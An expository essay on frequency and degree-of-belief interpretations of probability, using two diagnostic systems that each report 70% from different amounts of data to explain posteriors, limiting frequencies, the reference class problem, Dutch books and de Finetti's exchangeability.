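# Frequency and belief interpretations of probability, and how an inference system should report its uncertainty

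## What a probability report says

A probability is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how likely something is. Mathematicians largely agree on the rules for calculating with probabilities, but philosophers and statisticians have long disagreed about what probabilities refer to. Some hold that a probability is a limiting frequency, the value that the share of cases with some feature approaches as the number of cases grows without end. Others hold that it is a credence, a degree of belief expressed as a number. The disagreement matters in practice whenever a person or a machine states a probability based on limited evidence.

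A diagnostic system has records of 10 earlier cases like the present one, 7 of them positive, and reports "70%". Another system has records of 1,000 such cases, 700 of them positive, and also reports "70%". A doctor would see the same figure from both. Most people would put more trust in the one based on 1,000 cases, though it takes some care to say what they would be trusting it for.

In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025) note that most such models, which estimate a patient's risk of illness or death from the patient's characteristics, give a single number with no indication of how uncertain it is. They built the same model of death within 30 days of a heart attack twice, once from 40,830 patients and once from 500 of them. For one patient, the model built from 500 patients gave a risk of 0.24, with a 95% uncertainty interval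 from about 0.08 to 0.58. Riley and colleagues also quote a member of a patient group for Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, whose family had heard "70% chance of survival" from a consultant and who later wondered "how reliable that figure could possibly have been".

### Outcome, underlying probability, credence

The 70% might describe the next outcome, the underlying probability, or the system's own state of belief, and the question "How sure are you of the 70%?" means something different in each case.

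In a diagnosis, the outcome is whether the present patient has the disease, which is already settled but unknown to the doctor. Either system can only report that it is 70% sure of a positive result, and the larger set of records gives no advantage here. Imrey and Dawid (2015) illustrate this with a coin in *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk*. We know in advance that the chance of tails is 50%, but we still cannot predict a single flip.

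The underlying probability, p, is a parameter, meaning an unknown quantity that a statistical model assumes to govern repeated outcomes. The two systems have very different amounts of evidence about p. If p were 0.5, seven or more positives in 10 cases would still occur about 17% of the time, so the small record hardly rules that value out. Seven hundred or more positives in 1,000 cases would practically never occur if p were 0.5.

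If 70% is the system's credence, meaning its degree of belief that the patient has the disease, there is no further probability for it to be unsure of. Dawid (2014) writes in *On Individual Risk* that there is no such thing as an "unknown probability" for someone who takes probabilities as personal betting odds. The two systems still differ in how far their credences would move if another case came in.

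Researchers have confused these questions in print. Dawid reproduces a 2007 argument by Hart and colleagues, critics of statistical scores for predicting violence. A player draws a card from a full deck and wins unless it is a diamond, so the chance of winning is 75%. Hart and colleagues put a 95% confidence interval around that figure. A confidence interval is a range made by a procedure that captures the true value in at least a stated share of repeated samples. They gave 74–76% for 10,000 deals, 66–82% for 100 deals, and 12–99% for a single deal. Dawid replies that the success rate on a single deal can only be 0 or 100%, which no interval usefully describes. The chance of winning is not in doubt either, since the make-up of the deck fixes it.

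Hart and colleagues applied the same reasoning to offenders. In one risk category, 35% of 116 people had committed further violence. The confidence interval for the group's risk ran from 0.27 to 0.44, and the supposed interval for an individual ran from 0.03 to 0.91. Hart and colleagues concluded that the scores were close to meaningless for individuals. Imrey and Dawid find both the mathematics and the interpretation wrong. A confidence interval for the group's risk narrows as records accumulate, roughly halving when the sample quadruples, while a range meant to contain the next observation barely changes.

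However, the 35% is an average over the category, and its members may have different risks. Imrey and Dawid point out that saying how much they differ requires data or assumptions about how risk varies from member to member, which the category's overall rate doesn't supply. The same is true of the diagnostic systems. In both, the reported probability depends on which cases count as "cases like the present one". Those cases form the reference class, the set in which someone counts a frequency.

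It can also be hard to tell how many past cases are "like" the present one. *Effective sample size* (Thomassen, le Cessie and colleagues, 2023) proposes counting them as the number of identical patients one would have to observe directly for their average outcome to have the same variance as the model's prediction for one patient. For a yes-or-no outcome with predicted risk r, this number is n = r(1 − r)/variance. In a set of 1,214 heart-attack patients, only 28 had arrived in shock, and the effective sample size for a new patient in shock was between about 22 and 56, depending on the patient's age. Telling that patient that the prediction rests on a study of 1,214 people would be true but rather misleading. The measure assumes that the model is correct, so it covers error from limited data but not from a badly chosen formula. The running example needs no conversion because every recorded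 case counts as equally similar, so the effective sample sizes are 10 and 1,000.

### The rules, and what they leave open

Whatever a probability is, nearly everyone wants it to obey three rules that the Russian mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov set down in 1933:

- No probability is negative.
- The probability that some possible outcome or other occurs is 1.
- If two outcomes cannot both occur, the probability that one or the other does is the sum of their probabilities.

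A system that gives 70% to "positive" must give 30% to "negative". The probability of A given B is defined as the probability of both together divided by the probability of B, provided B's probability is above zero. The system uses this formula to update a probability when it gets new evidence.

The rules of probability let us calculate some probabilities from others. They assign 1 to the certain event and 0 to the impossible one, but they don't otherwise determine the initial probabilities (*Interpretations of Probability*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2002). A system that reported 5% positive and 95% negative after seeing seven positives in 10 would break none of these rules. Suitably scaled lengths and masses also follow them, though nobody considers those probabilities. We need an interpretation to decide which numbers to start from and what would make them good ones.

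Ordinary users of probabilities interpret them in different ways. Dawid describes a 2005 survey in which Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant. Some thought that three in ten meteorologists expected rain, and others took the figure as the amount of rain. According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, the standard meaning among meteorologists is that when weather conditions are like today's, it rains the next day in three out of ten cases.

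That answer is a version of the frequency interpretation, which assigns probabilities to classes of cases. On this view, 70% means that 70% of cases would be positive if the class continued without end. The observed seven in 10 is evidence about that share, but no finite record can settle it. Richard von Mises, who developed the view most fully, accepted that it does not apply to individuals. He said the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". A strict follower of von Mises would take the system's 70% as a statement about patients of this type, not about the patient in the room.

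On the belief reading, the 70% for that patient expresses how confident someone is in a positive result, given what they know. The usual way to make this precise is with a bet. Someone with a credence of 0.7 regards 70 cents as the fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the result is positive. Two forecasters with different information can hold different credences without either having miscalculated. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"*, an online explainer, says this reading is common among AI researchers, who often build programs that manipulate probability distributions of this kind. A program's "belief" need only be the number it uses where a person would use a degree of confidence.

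Propensity theorists instead take a probability to be the physical tendency of a set-up, such as a coin and the way someone tosses it, to produce a result. Logical theorists take it to be the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis, regardless of what anyone believes. The propensity interpretation doesn't suit a diagnosis well, because the patient already has the disease or doesn't. Arbital makes the same point about a coin that has landed under someone's hand. The coin is already heads or tails, so the 50% reflects the observer's ignorance.

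### From seven in ten to a distribution over p

In *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances* (1763), Bayes asked almost exactly what the doctor would want to know. Given the number of times an event has happened and failed to happen, what is the chance that its probability lies between any two chosen values? Abraham de Moivre had already worked on the converse problem of how far the observed proportion is likely to stray from a given probability.

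Bayes imagined a level square table. Someone throws a ball that is equally likely to stop anywhere on it, then draws a line through that point, parallel to one edge. The fraction of the table on one side of the line is p. The person then throws a second ball repeatedly, and each time we learn only whether it stopped on that side. Suppose it did so in seven of ten throws. The problem is to say where the line is.

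Before the second ball moves, every position of the line is equally probable. This uniform distribution is the prior, the probability distribution over the unknown before taking the data into account. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for each possible value of p. For a particular sequence of seven positives and three negatives, it is p⁷(1 − p)³. This is 0.0022 at p = 0.7 and 0.0010 at p = 0.5, so the data favour 0.7 over 0.5 by a factor of about 2.3. With 700 positives in 1,000, the factor is above 10³⁵.

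Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives the posterior, which is the distribution over p given the data. Here it is 1320 × p⁷(1 − p)³, the Beta(8, 4) distribution, whose parameters are the numbers of positives and negatives with one added to each. Its mean is 8/12, or about 0.667. This is also the right credence that the next case will be positive, because the mean weights each possible value of p by its probability.

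| | 7 positive of 10 | 700 positive of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Posterior from a uniform prior | Beta(8, 4) | Beta(701, 301) |
| Mean, i.e. credence that the next case is positive | 0.667 | 0.700 |
| Standard deviation of p | 0.131 | 0.014 |
| Posterior probability that p is below 0.5 | 0.113 | practically 0 |
| Mean after one further negative case | 0.615 | 0.699 |

So a system that started with a uniform prior and had data from 10 cases should report 67%. The reported 70% is the raw proportion, which is also the value of p where the posterior peaks. With 1,000 cases, the difference hardly matters.

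The prior matters more when data are few. A system whose prior was equivalent to 20 earlier cases, split evenly, would estimate p at 0.567 after seven positives in 10, but at 0.696 after 700 in 1,000. The uniform prior is not obviously neutral. Spreading belief evenly over p gives a prior chance of one half that p exceeds 0.5, but spreading it evenly over p², which seems no less impartial, gives three quarters. Richard Price, who sent Bayes's essay to the Royal Society after Bayes died, reported that Bayes doubted whether everyone would find the equal-chances assumption reasonable for an event about which we know nothing. Bayes therefore based the proof on the table, where the assumption holds by construction, and argued in a separate note for using it more widely.

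### Certain of the outcome, certain of the probability

One can be certain of an outcome, giving it a probability of 0 or 1, without being certain of the value of a probability p, and vice versa. Being certain of p means putting all one's belief on a single value, such as 0.7. Someone who knows that a coin is fair is certain that p is 0.5 but has no idea how the next toss will land. If a laboratory confirms the present patient's disease, that outcome now has probability 1, but p for patients of this type is nearly as uncertain as before. The posterior moves from Beta(8, 4) to Beta(9, 4), and its standard deviation falls only from 0.131 to 0.123.

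More records help the system estimate p. They make individual outcomes predictable only if they let the system sort patients into groups whose risks are close to 0 or 1, which may not be possible for many diseases. A doctor who asks how far to trust the 70% is asking how accurate that estimate is.

In the model used here, a system starts from a uniform prior, and no finite number of cases can make it certain that p is 0.7. Its posterior will still give some probability, however small, to every interval between 0 and 1. The system could be certain only if its prior had put all the probability on 0.7, and then neither the 10 cases nor the 1,000 would have changed its belief.

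## Probability as limiting frequency, and why no record fixes its value

The simplest frequency interpretation defines a probability as a proportion that someone could count. The English logician John Venn, discussing male and female births in 1876, wrote that "probability is nothing but that proportion". Taken literally, this means that if seven of the 10 recorded cases in the running example were positive, the probability for that class is exactly 0.7, with no uncertainty. But a fair coin sometimes lands heads nine times in 10, and on this definition its probability of heads would then be 90%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a coin tossed only once would have a probability of heads of either 0 or 1, and that every coin tossed an odd number of times would be biased.

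Partly for these reasons, Venn, von Mises and the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach turned to endless sequences. On their view, the probability of an outcome is its limiting frequency in such a sequence. This means that for any margin, however small, the proportion of that outcome eventually stays within that margin of the limit. The 10 records, or the 1,000, are only the start of the sequence.

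### Collectives and gambling systems

Von Mises thought that a limit was not enough. A sequence that alternates heads and tails forever has a limiting frequency of one half for heads, yet a gambler who noticed the pattern could win every bet. Real coins offer no such opportunity. Von Mises therefore reserved the word "probability" for what he called collectives, infinite sequences of outcomes that meet two conditions:

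- The proportion of each outcome has a limit.
- That limit stays the same in any infinite subsequence that a gambler could select by a rule, deciding whether to include each trial before seeing its outcome.

Von Mises called the condition on subsequences the "law of the excluded gambling system". *Remarks on the use of objective probabilities in Bell-CHSH inequalities* (2022) illustrates it with rain in October. If October days form a collective, rain should be as frequent on October Tuesdays as on October days in general. Selecting only the days after a rainy day would probably raise the frequency, since wet weather tends to persist. If it does, October days are not a collective.

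It is hard to say which rules should count. No interesting sequence could pass the test for every conceivable rule, because some rule will select all the heads and nothing else. Von Mises fixed a set of rules in advance for each problem, and in 1940 the logician Alonzo Church proposed admitting every rule that a computer could follow. *Hypothetical frequencies as approximations* (Steeger 2022) recounts an awkward result that Jean Ville proved in 1939. For any set of rules that can be numbered in a list, including Church's, there is a collective for a fair coin in which the proportion of heads eventually approaches one half only from above. Someone who bets on heads every time is then sure to be ahead at some point and can stop betting. Reichenbach required less than von Mises, excluding only sequences without a limit, and the frequentists discussed below mostly follow him.

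There is a good case for the frequency view. *A unified interpretation of probability* (Vervoort, 2026) argues that scientists determine every experimental probability by counting relative frequencies. A physicist may calculate a probability from quantum mechanics, but has to check it by repeating the experiment and counting the outcomes. People who follow the same protocol get the same figure, within experimental error, whatever they believed beforehand. For example, the speeds of the molecules in a gas follow a probability distribution that determines the temperature, and everyone who reads the thermometer gets the same number.

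The view also explains why probabilities obey Kolmogorov's rules. A proportion is never negative, the proportions of all the outcomes add up to 1, and if two outcomes cannot occur together, the count for "one or the other" is the sum of their counts. All this is true at every stage of the sequence, so it is true of the limits. (The argument does not extend to sums over infinitely many outcomes, which Kolmogorov's full theory also covers.)

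Insurance works for a similar reason. If every claim costs the same, an insurer with 100,000 policies needs to know only how many customers will die this year, not which ones. If the death rate is steady at 1% and the deaths are independent, there will be about 1,000 claims, and in 19 years out of 20 the number will be within about 62 of that. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, thinks we have probabilities at all because good ones let us predict how many events in a set will occur without knowing which.

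### Why nobody can observe the limit

Suppose that after the first 1,000 cases, 700 of them positive, the sequence continues with 20% positives forever. After a million cases the overall proportion is 20.05%, and the limit is 20%. The sequence could instead approach any other limit between 0 and 1, because a fixed number of early cases makes up a smaller and smaller share of the total. A record of 1,000 cases, or of a billion, is therefore logically compatible with every possible limit.

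In *Fifteen Arguments Against Hypothetical Frequentism* (2009), Hájek objects that limiting frequencies are "unknowable in the strongest sense". To observe one, someone would have to live forever or carry out the trials faster and faster, so that infinitely many fit into a finite time.

Hájek also objects that the limit depends on the order of the trials. Half of the whole numbers are even if we list them as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. If we list them as 1, 3, 5, 2, 7, 9, 11, 4 and so on, every number still appears once, but only one in four is even. Other orders give any limit we like. Finite records don't have this problem, since 700 patients out of 1,000 is the same proportion whether the hospital files them by date or by surname. Hájek imagines someone tossing a coin on a train that shuttles back and forth. Two thirds of the tosses are heads if we order them by time, but only half are if we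 order them from west to east. Vervoort replies that a probability belongs to the results in the order in which the experimenter obtains them. He also points out that the outcomes in Hájek's example follow a perfectly regular pattern, so some mechanism must be producing it. This answers the train example, but it seems to settle the general question by stipulation.

Hájek's objection about missing facts is harder to answer. Real sequences stop, because coins wear out and diseases disappear, so "limiting frequency" has to mean the limit the sequence would have had if it had gone on forever. Suppose someone tosses a coin nine times and then destroys it. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey compared asking how the tenth toss would have landed to asking for the mass of the tenth planet. Hájek thinks the toss is the worse case, because saying it would have landed heads denies that it was a matter of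 chance. If there are no facts about any of the missing tosses, it's hard to see what would make a claim about their limit true. A frequentist could answer that the overall proportion is settled even though no single toss is. But then something other than outcomes must settle it, such as the coin's symmetry, and this comes close to the propensity interpretation.

### The reply from the law of large numbers

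The usual reply is that a long record is good evidence about the limit even if it proves nothing. The law of large numbers supports this. If trials are independent and each has the same probability p of a positive result, the observed proportion will probably be close to p, and closer as the number of trials n grows. An inequality due to the statistician Wassily Hoeffding gives a figure. The probability that the observed proportion misses p by ε or more is at most

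2 × exp(−2nε²)

For 1,000 trials and a margin of 0.05, the exponent is −5 and the bound is 1.35%. This bound holds for any p, but if p is 0.7, the actual chance of a miss that large is only about 0.06%. For 10 trials the formula gives 1.9, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. Reducing the margin to 0.01 while keeping the 1.35% bound takes 25,000 trials.

But the 1.35% is itself a probability. On the frequency view, it must mean that in an endless series of batches of 1,000 trials, the observed proportion would miss p by 0.05 or more in at most 1.35% of batches. Nobody can observe this limiting frequency either. We could apply the law again to batches of batches, but this would give another probability with the same problem. A stronger version of the law states that the proportion converges to p with probability 1. *Towards a Strictly Frequentist Theory of Imprecise Probability*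 (Fröhlich, Derr and Williamson, 2023) points out that this is not true of every sequence, and that we would need some justification for treating the exceptions as negligible. One exception is a fair coin that lands heads forever.

Independence is a further assumption, and a frequentist has to define it by limiting frequencies too. If it fails, a large error can become much more likely. Suppose p is 0.7 and the 1,000 records are 100 copies each of 10 patients' results. The observed frequency then has about a 73% chance of missing p by 0.05 or more. Real records are rarely that bad, but patients from one household or one laboratory batch can resemble each other more than independence allows.

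Höltgen uses a version of Hoeffding's inequality that avoids part of this difficulty. Suppose 100,000 people will ever come to a hospital with a certain complaint, and consider every possible sample of 1,000 of them. The proportion of positives differs from the population's by 0.05 or more in at most 1.35% of these samples. This result comes from counting combinations, so it does not require independence or an infinite sequence. However, the hospital can use it to justify trusting its own sample only if there is reason to think the sample is unbiased. The first 1,000 patients to arrive are not a random draw from everyone who will come over the next 20 years, so Höltgen does not offer the result as a proof that the future will resemble the past.

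### One patient, several frequencies

Even with every limit known, a doctor would still have to choose among them. Suppose that the present patient is a woman of 35, and that the 1,000 records break down like this:

| Class the patient belongs to | Records | Positive | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with these symptoms | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| Women | 400 | 320 | 80% |
| People under 40 | 300 | 150 | 50% |
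| Women under 40 | 20 | 13 | 65% |

Each figure is correct for its class, and the frequency view gives no single probability for this patient. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. More records would make each of the four estimates more accurate without showing which one to use.

The narrowest class, which would be the natural one to use, has only 20 records here. One could also narrow it further, to women of exactly 35, then to those who arrived on a Tuesday, until the patient is the only member and the frequency is 0 or 1, so somebody has to judge which details matter. Höltgen gives the example of the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her she had an 87% risk of breast cancer. The figure presumably came from data on women with a particular genetic mutation, and other doctors might have classified her differently.

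Von Mises accepted that a probability makes sense only relative to a collective. Vervoort likewise ties each probability to a well-defined experiment, and considers the problem solved. This explains how all four figures can be right at once, but the doctor still needs to act on one of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, other interpretations arguably face versions of the problem too.

### Attempts to repair the definition

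Steeger's defence does not require belief in an infinite sequence. It relies on the philosopher John Norton's distinction between an approximation, an inexact description of something, and an idealization, a separate and possibly fictional system that resembles it. The ratio of a sphere's surface area to its volume is 3/r, which approaches 0 as the radius r grows. Zero is a good approximation for a very large sphere, even though no infinite sphere exists. Steeger likewise treats the probability of an outcome in a finite class as a limiting value that matches the actual frequency in that class to within a stated tolerance.

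This avoids many of Hájek's objections. Reordering cannot change a finite frequency, and nobody has to say how the tenth toss would have landed. In the medical case, if the class includes future patients, the 1,000 records still don't determine the frequency, though someone could eventually count it.

A drawback is that probabilities become somewhat imprecise. With a tolerance of 0.05, the values 0.5 and 0.5001 describe a coin equally well, so Steeger chooses between them by convention. Persi Diaconis and colleagues calculated that a tossed coin lands on the side it started from about 51% of the time. This bias is negligible at a tolerance of 0.05, but not at a tolerance below 0.01 with a quarter of a million tosses. For a coin that someone tosses once and destroys, Steeger appeals to what would have happened in a large but finite number of tosses, which is still hypothetical, though more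 modest than the hypothetical Hájek criticizes.

Vervoort keeps more of von Mises's definition. In his revised version, an outcome has a probability only if one can repeat the experiment under specified conditions and the outcome's frequency settles to within some precision δ of a constant. The conditions cover the object, what sets it in motion and what registers the result. For a die, these are the die, the throwing hand and the table. Putting glue on the table could change the probabilities, and a die that slowly evaporated on one side might have no probabilities because its frequencies might not settle.

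Stable frequencies can be hard to find. Vervoort describes physicists studying oil droplets that bounce across a vibrating film of oil, who may have needed months or even years to find conditions under which the droplets' paths had stable frequencies. He doubts that the number of patients in a hospital division on a given day has a true probability distribution, because a new vaccine, for example, could shift the frequencies during data collection. The same worry applies to the diagnostic systems. If the disease is becoming more common, the 70% may be an average over changing conditions rather than an estimate of a single p.

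The definition still doesn't allow a finite record to establish a probability, because a frequency that has stayed within δ up to the thousandth trial could leave that range later. Vervoort replies that no scientific hypothesis is confirmed with certainty, and that physicists who saw a stable frequency drift would look for a change in the conditions. This is sensible practice, and probably the best answer a frequentist has. But Vervoort also calls conditions "identical" insofar as they produce a stable distribution, so it is hard to see what could count against the claim that identical conditions produce stable frequencies.

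Fröhlich and colleagues drop the assumption that frequencies settle down at all. No finite set of data could refute that assumption, they note, and they cite experimental evidence of frequencies that keep fluctuating over very long periods. A simple sequence without a limit consists of alternating blocks of 1s and 0s, each twice as long as the one before:

| Block just completed | Trials so far | 1s so far | Frequency of 1s |
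|---|---|---|---|
| 1 one | 1 | 1 | 1.000 |
| 2 zeros | 3 | 1 | 0.333 |
| 4 ones | 7 | 5 | 0.714 |
| 8 zeros | 15 | 5 | 0.333 |
| 16 ones | 31 | 21 | 0.677 |
| 32 zeros | 63 | 21 | 0.333 |
| 64 ones | 127 | 85 | 0.669 |
| 128 zeros | 255 | 85 | 0.333 |

Each block is slightly longer than everything before it, so it pulls the overall frequency back. The frequency keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3, and the swings take longer and longer. On the standard frequency view, the outcome "1" has no probability here. Fröhlich and colleagues assign it a lower probability of 1/3 and an upper probability of 2/3, the lowest and highest values to which the frequency keeps returning. Together these bounds describe a credal set, a set of probability distributions used in place of a single one.

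Someone who could see the entire infinite sequence would still report a range from 1/3 to 2/3, so the range does not come from a shortage of data. Someone with a finite record could not tell whether the frequency converges. They would report 67% if they stopped after 127 trials and 33% if they stopped after 255. Fröhlich and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that no finite part of a sequence has any bearing on its limit, and they expect to need assumptions about randomness before they can use their theory to conclude much about real data.

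### Error rates

Frequentists can still make claims about how often a procedure goes wrong. For example, suppose a procedure runs 1,000 independent trials and reports the observed proportion plus or minus 0.05. By Hoeffding's bound, the reported range will fail to contain p in at most 1.35% of uses, whatever p is. Jerzy Neyman's confidence intervals rest on the same kind of guarantee.

A simulation can check such a claim. A programmer sets p to 0.7, generates 1,000 outcomes by computer, and repeats this 100,000 times. About 60 of the resulting ranges should miss 0.7. *Does statistics have an ontology?* (2013), which defends this approach to statistics, requires the error probabilities in a model to approximate the actual ones, and accepts simulation as one way of checking them. The simulation can't show that real patients behave like the computer's independent trials. Checking that requires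 evidence about how the hospital collected its records.

The error rate describes the procedure, and the particular range from 65% to 75% either contains p or doesn't. A strict frequentist can tell the doctor that the method's estimates are rarely off by as much as 0.05, but will not give a probability that this estimate is.

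## Probability as degree of belief, and what a believer can be certain of

Someone who takes probabilities to be degrees of belief can give the doctor the number that a strict frequentist won't. A system that starts from a uniform prior and receives 700 positives in 1,000 should assign a probability of more than 99.9% to p being within 0.05 of 0.70. After 7 positives in 10, that probability should be only 29%.

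The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti, who held the belief view in its purest form, thought that error rates could not replace a degree of belief. In *Recent Suggestions for the Reconciliation of Theories of Probability* (1951), he imagines an inspector who receives only defective goods and accepts every hundredth item. Only 1% of the inspector's decisions are wrong, but that 1% includes every acceptance. A procedure's low error rate can therefore be worthless to someone who wants to know whether a particular acceptance is correct.

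### The case for degrees of belief

The British philosopher Frank Ramsey and de Finetti developed the view separately in the 1920s and 1930s, and the American statistician Leonard Savage gave it its best-known axioms in 1954. The view is attractive partly because it applies to single events. De Finetti applied it equally to uncertainty about the future, a forgotten past, or a calculation that nobody has done.

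Credences also change as information about the case comes in. In *Probability Theory as Logic*, Jaynes (1990) gives the example of 10 trials in which the probability of eight or more successes is 0.46 beforehand. If only three of the first six trials succeed, eight successes are impossible, and the 0.46 no longer matters to anyone interested in this series.

Credences can also guide decisions directly. Suppose that leaving a sick patient untreated does three times as much harm as treating a healthy one. The doctor should then treat whenever their credence that the patient is sick is above 25%. The doctor can reach that conclusion without considering an endless sequence of patients.

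The best-known argument that credences must obey the rules of probability is that an agent who breaks them can be made to lose money for certain. Suppose a system has a credence of 0.7 that the result is positive and 0.4 that it is negative. It then considers 70 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays one dollar if the result is positive, and 40 cents a fair price for one that pays a dollar if the result is negative. A bookmaker sells it both for $1.10. Exactly one ticket pays, so the system loses 10 cents either way. If its credences were 0.7 and 0.2, the bookmaker would buy both tickets from it for 90 cents and gain 10 cents. Similar sets of bets guarantee a loss for an agent who breaks the other rules, including the formula for conditional probability.

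If credences obey the rules of probability, no finite package of bets at their fair prices can lose money in every case. Each bet has an average gain of zero when its outcomes are weighted by those credences, so the package does too. A package that lost money in every case would have a negative average gain.

The system in the example values two tickets at a total of $1.10 although together they are certain to pay a dollar. This is a mistake even if the system never bets, so the fact that people can refuse to bet is a weak objection. The assumption that there is a single fair price for both buying and selling is more open to doubt. Someone who would buy at 60 cents and sell at 80 can avoid a sure loss without having a credence of exactly 0.7.

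Another difficulty is that the rates at which people bet can depend on how much they would value money in each outcome, as well as on their beliefs, as Nau (2001) notes in *De Finetti was Right*. A patient who would badly need money if ill might pay extra for a ticket that pays out in that case. Most later authors, from Savage on, have tried to separate belief from value.

Savage's approach begins with preferences between options. *The Bayesian Way* (Sosa, Martínez and Cruz-Reyes, 2025) sets out five axioms for such preferences. One requires preferences to be transitive. Another requires that if someone would rather have a prize depend on event E than on event F, the same holds for any other prize. Together, the axioms imply that an agent's degrees of belief obey the rules of probability and that the agent maximizes expected utility, the average value of the consequences weighted by those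 beliefs. Ramsey had moved in a similar direction by 1929. In the postscript *Probability and Partial Belief*, he stopped treating subjective probability as a psychological quantity and made it a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximize expected utility.

### What there is to be certain of

A subjectivist of de Finetti's kind cannot be certain that 0.7 is the correct probability, because there is no correct value for it to match. *Probability Does Not Exist (Part III)*, a post on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, reproduces the 1974 preface in which de Finetti wrote "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST" and compared belief in objective probabilities to belief in fairies and witches. *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST"* (Costa, 2026) explains that he was denying that nature contains probabilities the way it contains masses and temperatures, not rejecting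 probability itself. We can still criticize a credence of 0.7 for ignoring evidence or clashing with the agent's other credences, but not for differing from a real probability of 0.6.

An agent might be certain of its own state of mind. De Finetti wrote that prior probabilities, because they express one's own belief, "cannot be unknown to oneself". If so, a perfectly self-aware system with a credence of 0.7 can be certain that its credence is 0.7. But this certainty is about the system, not the patient, and it would be the same whether the 0.7 rested on 10 records or none.

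A real system may lack even this knowledge. Many statistical models have no exact formula for the posterior, so programs estimate it by random sampling. Suppose a program starts with a uniform prior on p, observes seven positives in 10, and uses 1,000 random draws to estimate the posterior probability that p is below 0.5. The exact answer is 0.113, but the estimate has a standard error of 0.01, so one run might give 0.10 and another 0.12. Anyone can check this estimate against the exact answer, but in a model with thousands of parameters there may be nothing to check it against, and the program remains uncertain about what its own prior and data imply.

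De Finetti's account seems to allow for uncertainty of this kind, since it covers things that we could compute but haven't. But under the rules of probability for sentences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives them, every logical truth has probability 1, however hard it is to prove. The British statistician Harold Jeffreys applied the same standard to mathematics. Nobody then knew the 10,000th digit in the expansion of e, but Jeffreys denied that this made the probability of a 5 equal to 0.1, since the rules of mathematics already determine the digit. Bayesian Spectacles sides with de Finetti, asking why we should have to take all of mathematics into account here when we don't have to consider all of physics for a coin toss. De Finetti's answer is the only usable one for a machine with limited computing time, though it means giving up some of the requirements of the rules.

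A system can also be wrong about its own credence. Suppose it reports 70% but buys and sells tickets as if the probability were 60%. On the betting definition, its credence is 60% and its report is false. This could easily happen if one process generates the reports and another makes the decisions. The system's prices may also be inconsistent, so that no single credence fits them all. Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part IV)* calls it somewhat contradictory to describe subjective probabilities as people's actual beliefs and also require them to be coherent, since people's actual beliefs are not coherent.

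### Unknown probabilities without believing in them

Statisticians often refer to an unknown probability p, which seems to be the kind of objective probability that de Finetti rejected. His representation theorem derives the use of p from beliefs about outcomes alone.

Suppose a system regards patients' results as exchangeable, meaning that their order makes no difference to their probability. Two positives followed by a negative are then exactly as probable as a negative followed by two positives. If the system would hold this view of any number of further patients, there is exactly one distribution μ over the numbers from 0 to 1 that gives the probability of every sequence. For a particular sequence of n results with k positives,

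P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫₀¹ pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ dμ(p)

This is what someone would calculate if they thought that a number p had been drawn from μ and that each result was then positive with probability p, independently of the others. *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity* (Poirier, 2010) describes such beliefs as mixtures of independent coin-tossing experiments. The system need not think that any such draw took place.

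For example, suppose the system assigns equal probability to every number of positives from 0 to n among any n patients. Seven positives in 10 can occur in 120 equally probable orders, so each order has a probability of 1/11 × 1/120, or 1/1,320. Eight positives in 11 can occur in 165 orders, so each has a probability of 1/12 × 1/165, or 1/1,980. Dividing the second probability by the first gives 0.667, the credence that the eleventh patient is positive after seven positives in the first 10. A uniform prior over p gives the same answer, but this calculation doesn't use p.

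De Finetti concluded that the trials are only exchangeable; they are not independent and do not have a constant probability. Each result changes the system's credence that the next will be positive, so the system cannot regard the results as independent. For the subjectivist, what others call the unknown p is the long-run proportion of positives, and μ is the system's opinion about that proportion.

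The theorem requires a series that could continue without end. If someone deals both cards from a pile of one red and one black, the two orders are equally probable, so the series is exchangeable. But no mixture of coin tosses fits it, because any mixture gives some probability to two reds or two blacks. The formula is nearly right for the start of a much longer exchangeable series.

Exchangeability is itself an opinion, and it may be a poor one. If a disease is spreading, for example, recent cases should count for more than old ones. A system that treats an unending series as exchangeable is certain that the proportion of positives will converge, so it gives zero probability to sequences in which the proportion never does, such as Fröhlich and colleagues' doubling blocks.

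### Same records, different numbers

The rules of probability do not determine μ. Four systems that all obey them could have these credences that the next patient is positive:

| Prior over p | After 7 positive of 10 | After 700 positive of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, or Beta(1, 1) | 0.667 | 0.700 |
| Beta(20, 20) | 0.540 | 0.692 |
| Beta(1, 149) | 0.050 | 0.610 |
| All probability on 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

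The Beta(20, 20) prior carries as much weight as 40 earlier cases split evenly. The Beta(1, 149) prior suits someone confident that the disease is very rare. A bookmaker could not set up bets that guaranteed a loss for any of the four.

For de Finetti, a uniform prior is as definite an opinion as any other. Using one to represent ignorance is like saying the temperature is zero degrees because you don't know it, and what you had claimed would depend on whether you meant Celsius or Fahrenheit. He was content for people to start from different opinions, partly because shared experience usually brings them together. Statisticians could then look for decision rules acceptable to people with many different priors.

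For example, if the rate of positives stays the same, the first two systems' credences differ by 0.127 after 10 cases, by 0.007 after 1,000, and by less than 0.001 after 10,000.

### Sure of reaching the truth

Two theorems make this agreement more precise. Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that if endless data would distinguish every possible value of the unknown from every other, an agent must be certain in advance that its posterior will close in on the true value. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins considered two agents who see the same data. They proved in 1962 that if the second agent gives positive probability to every event that the first does, the first must be certain that their predictions about the whole future will become arbitrarily close.

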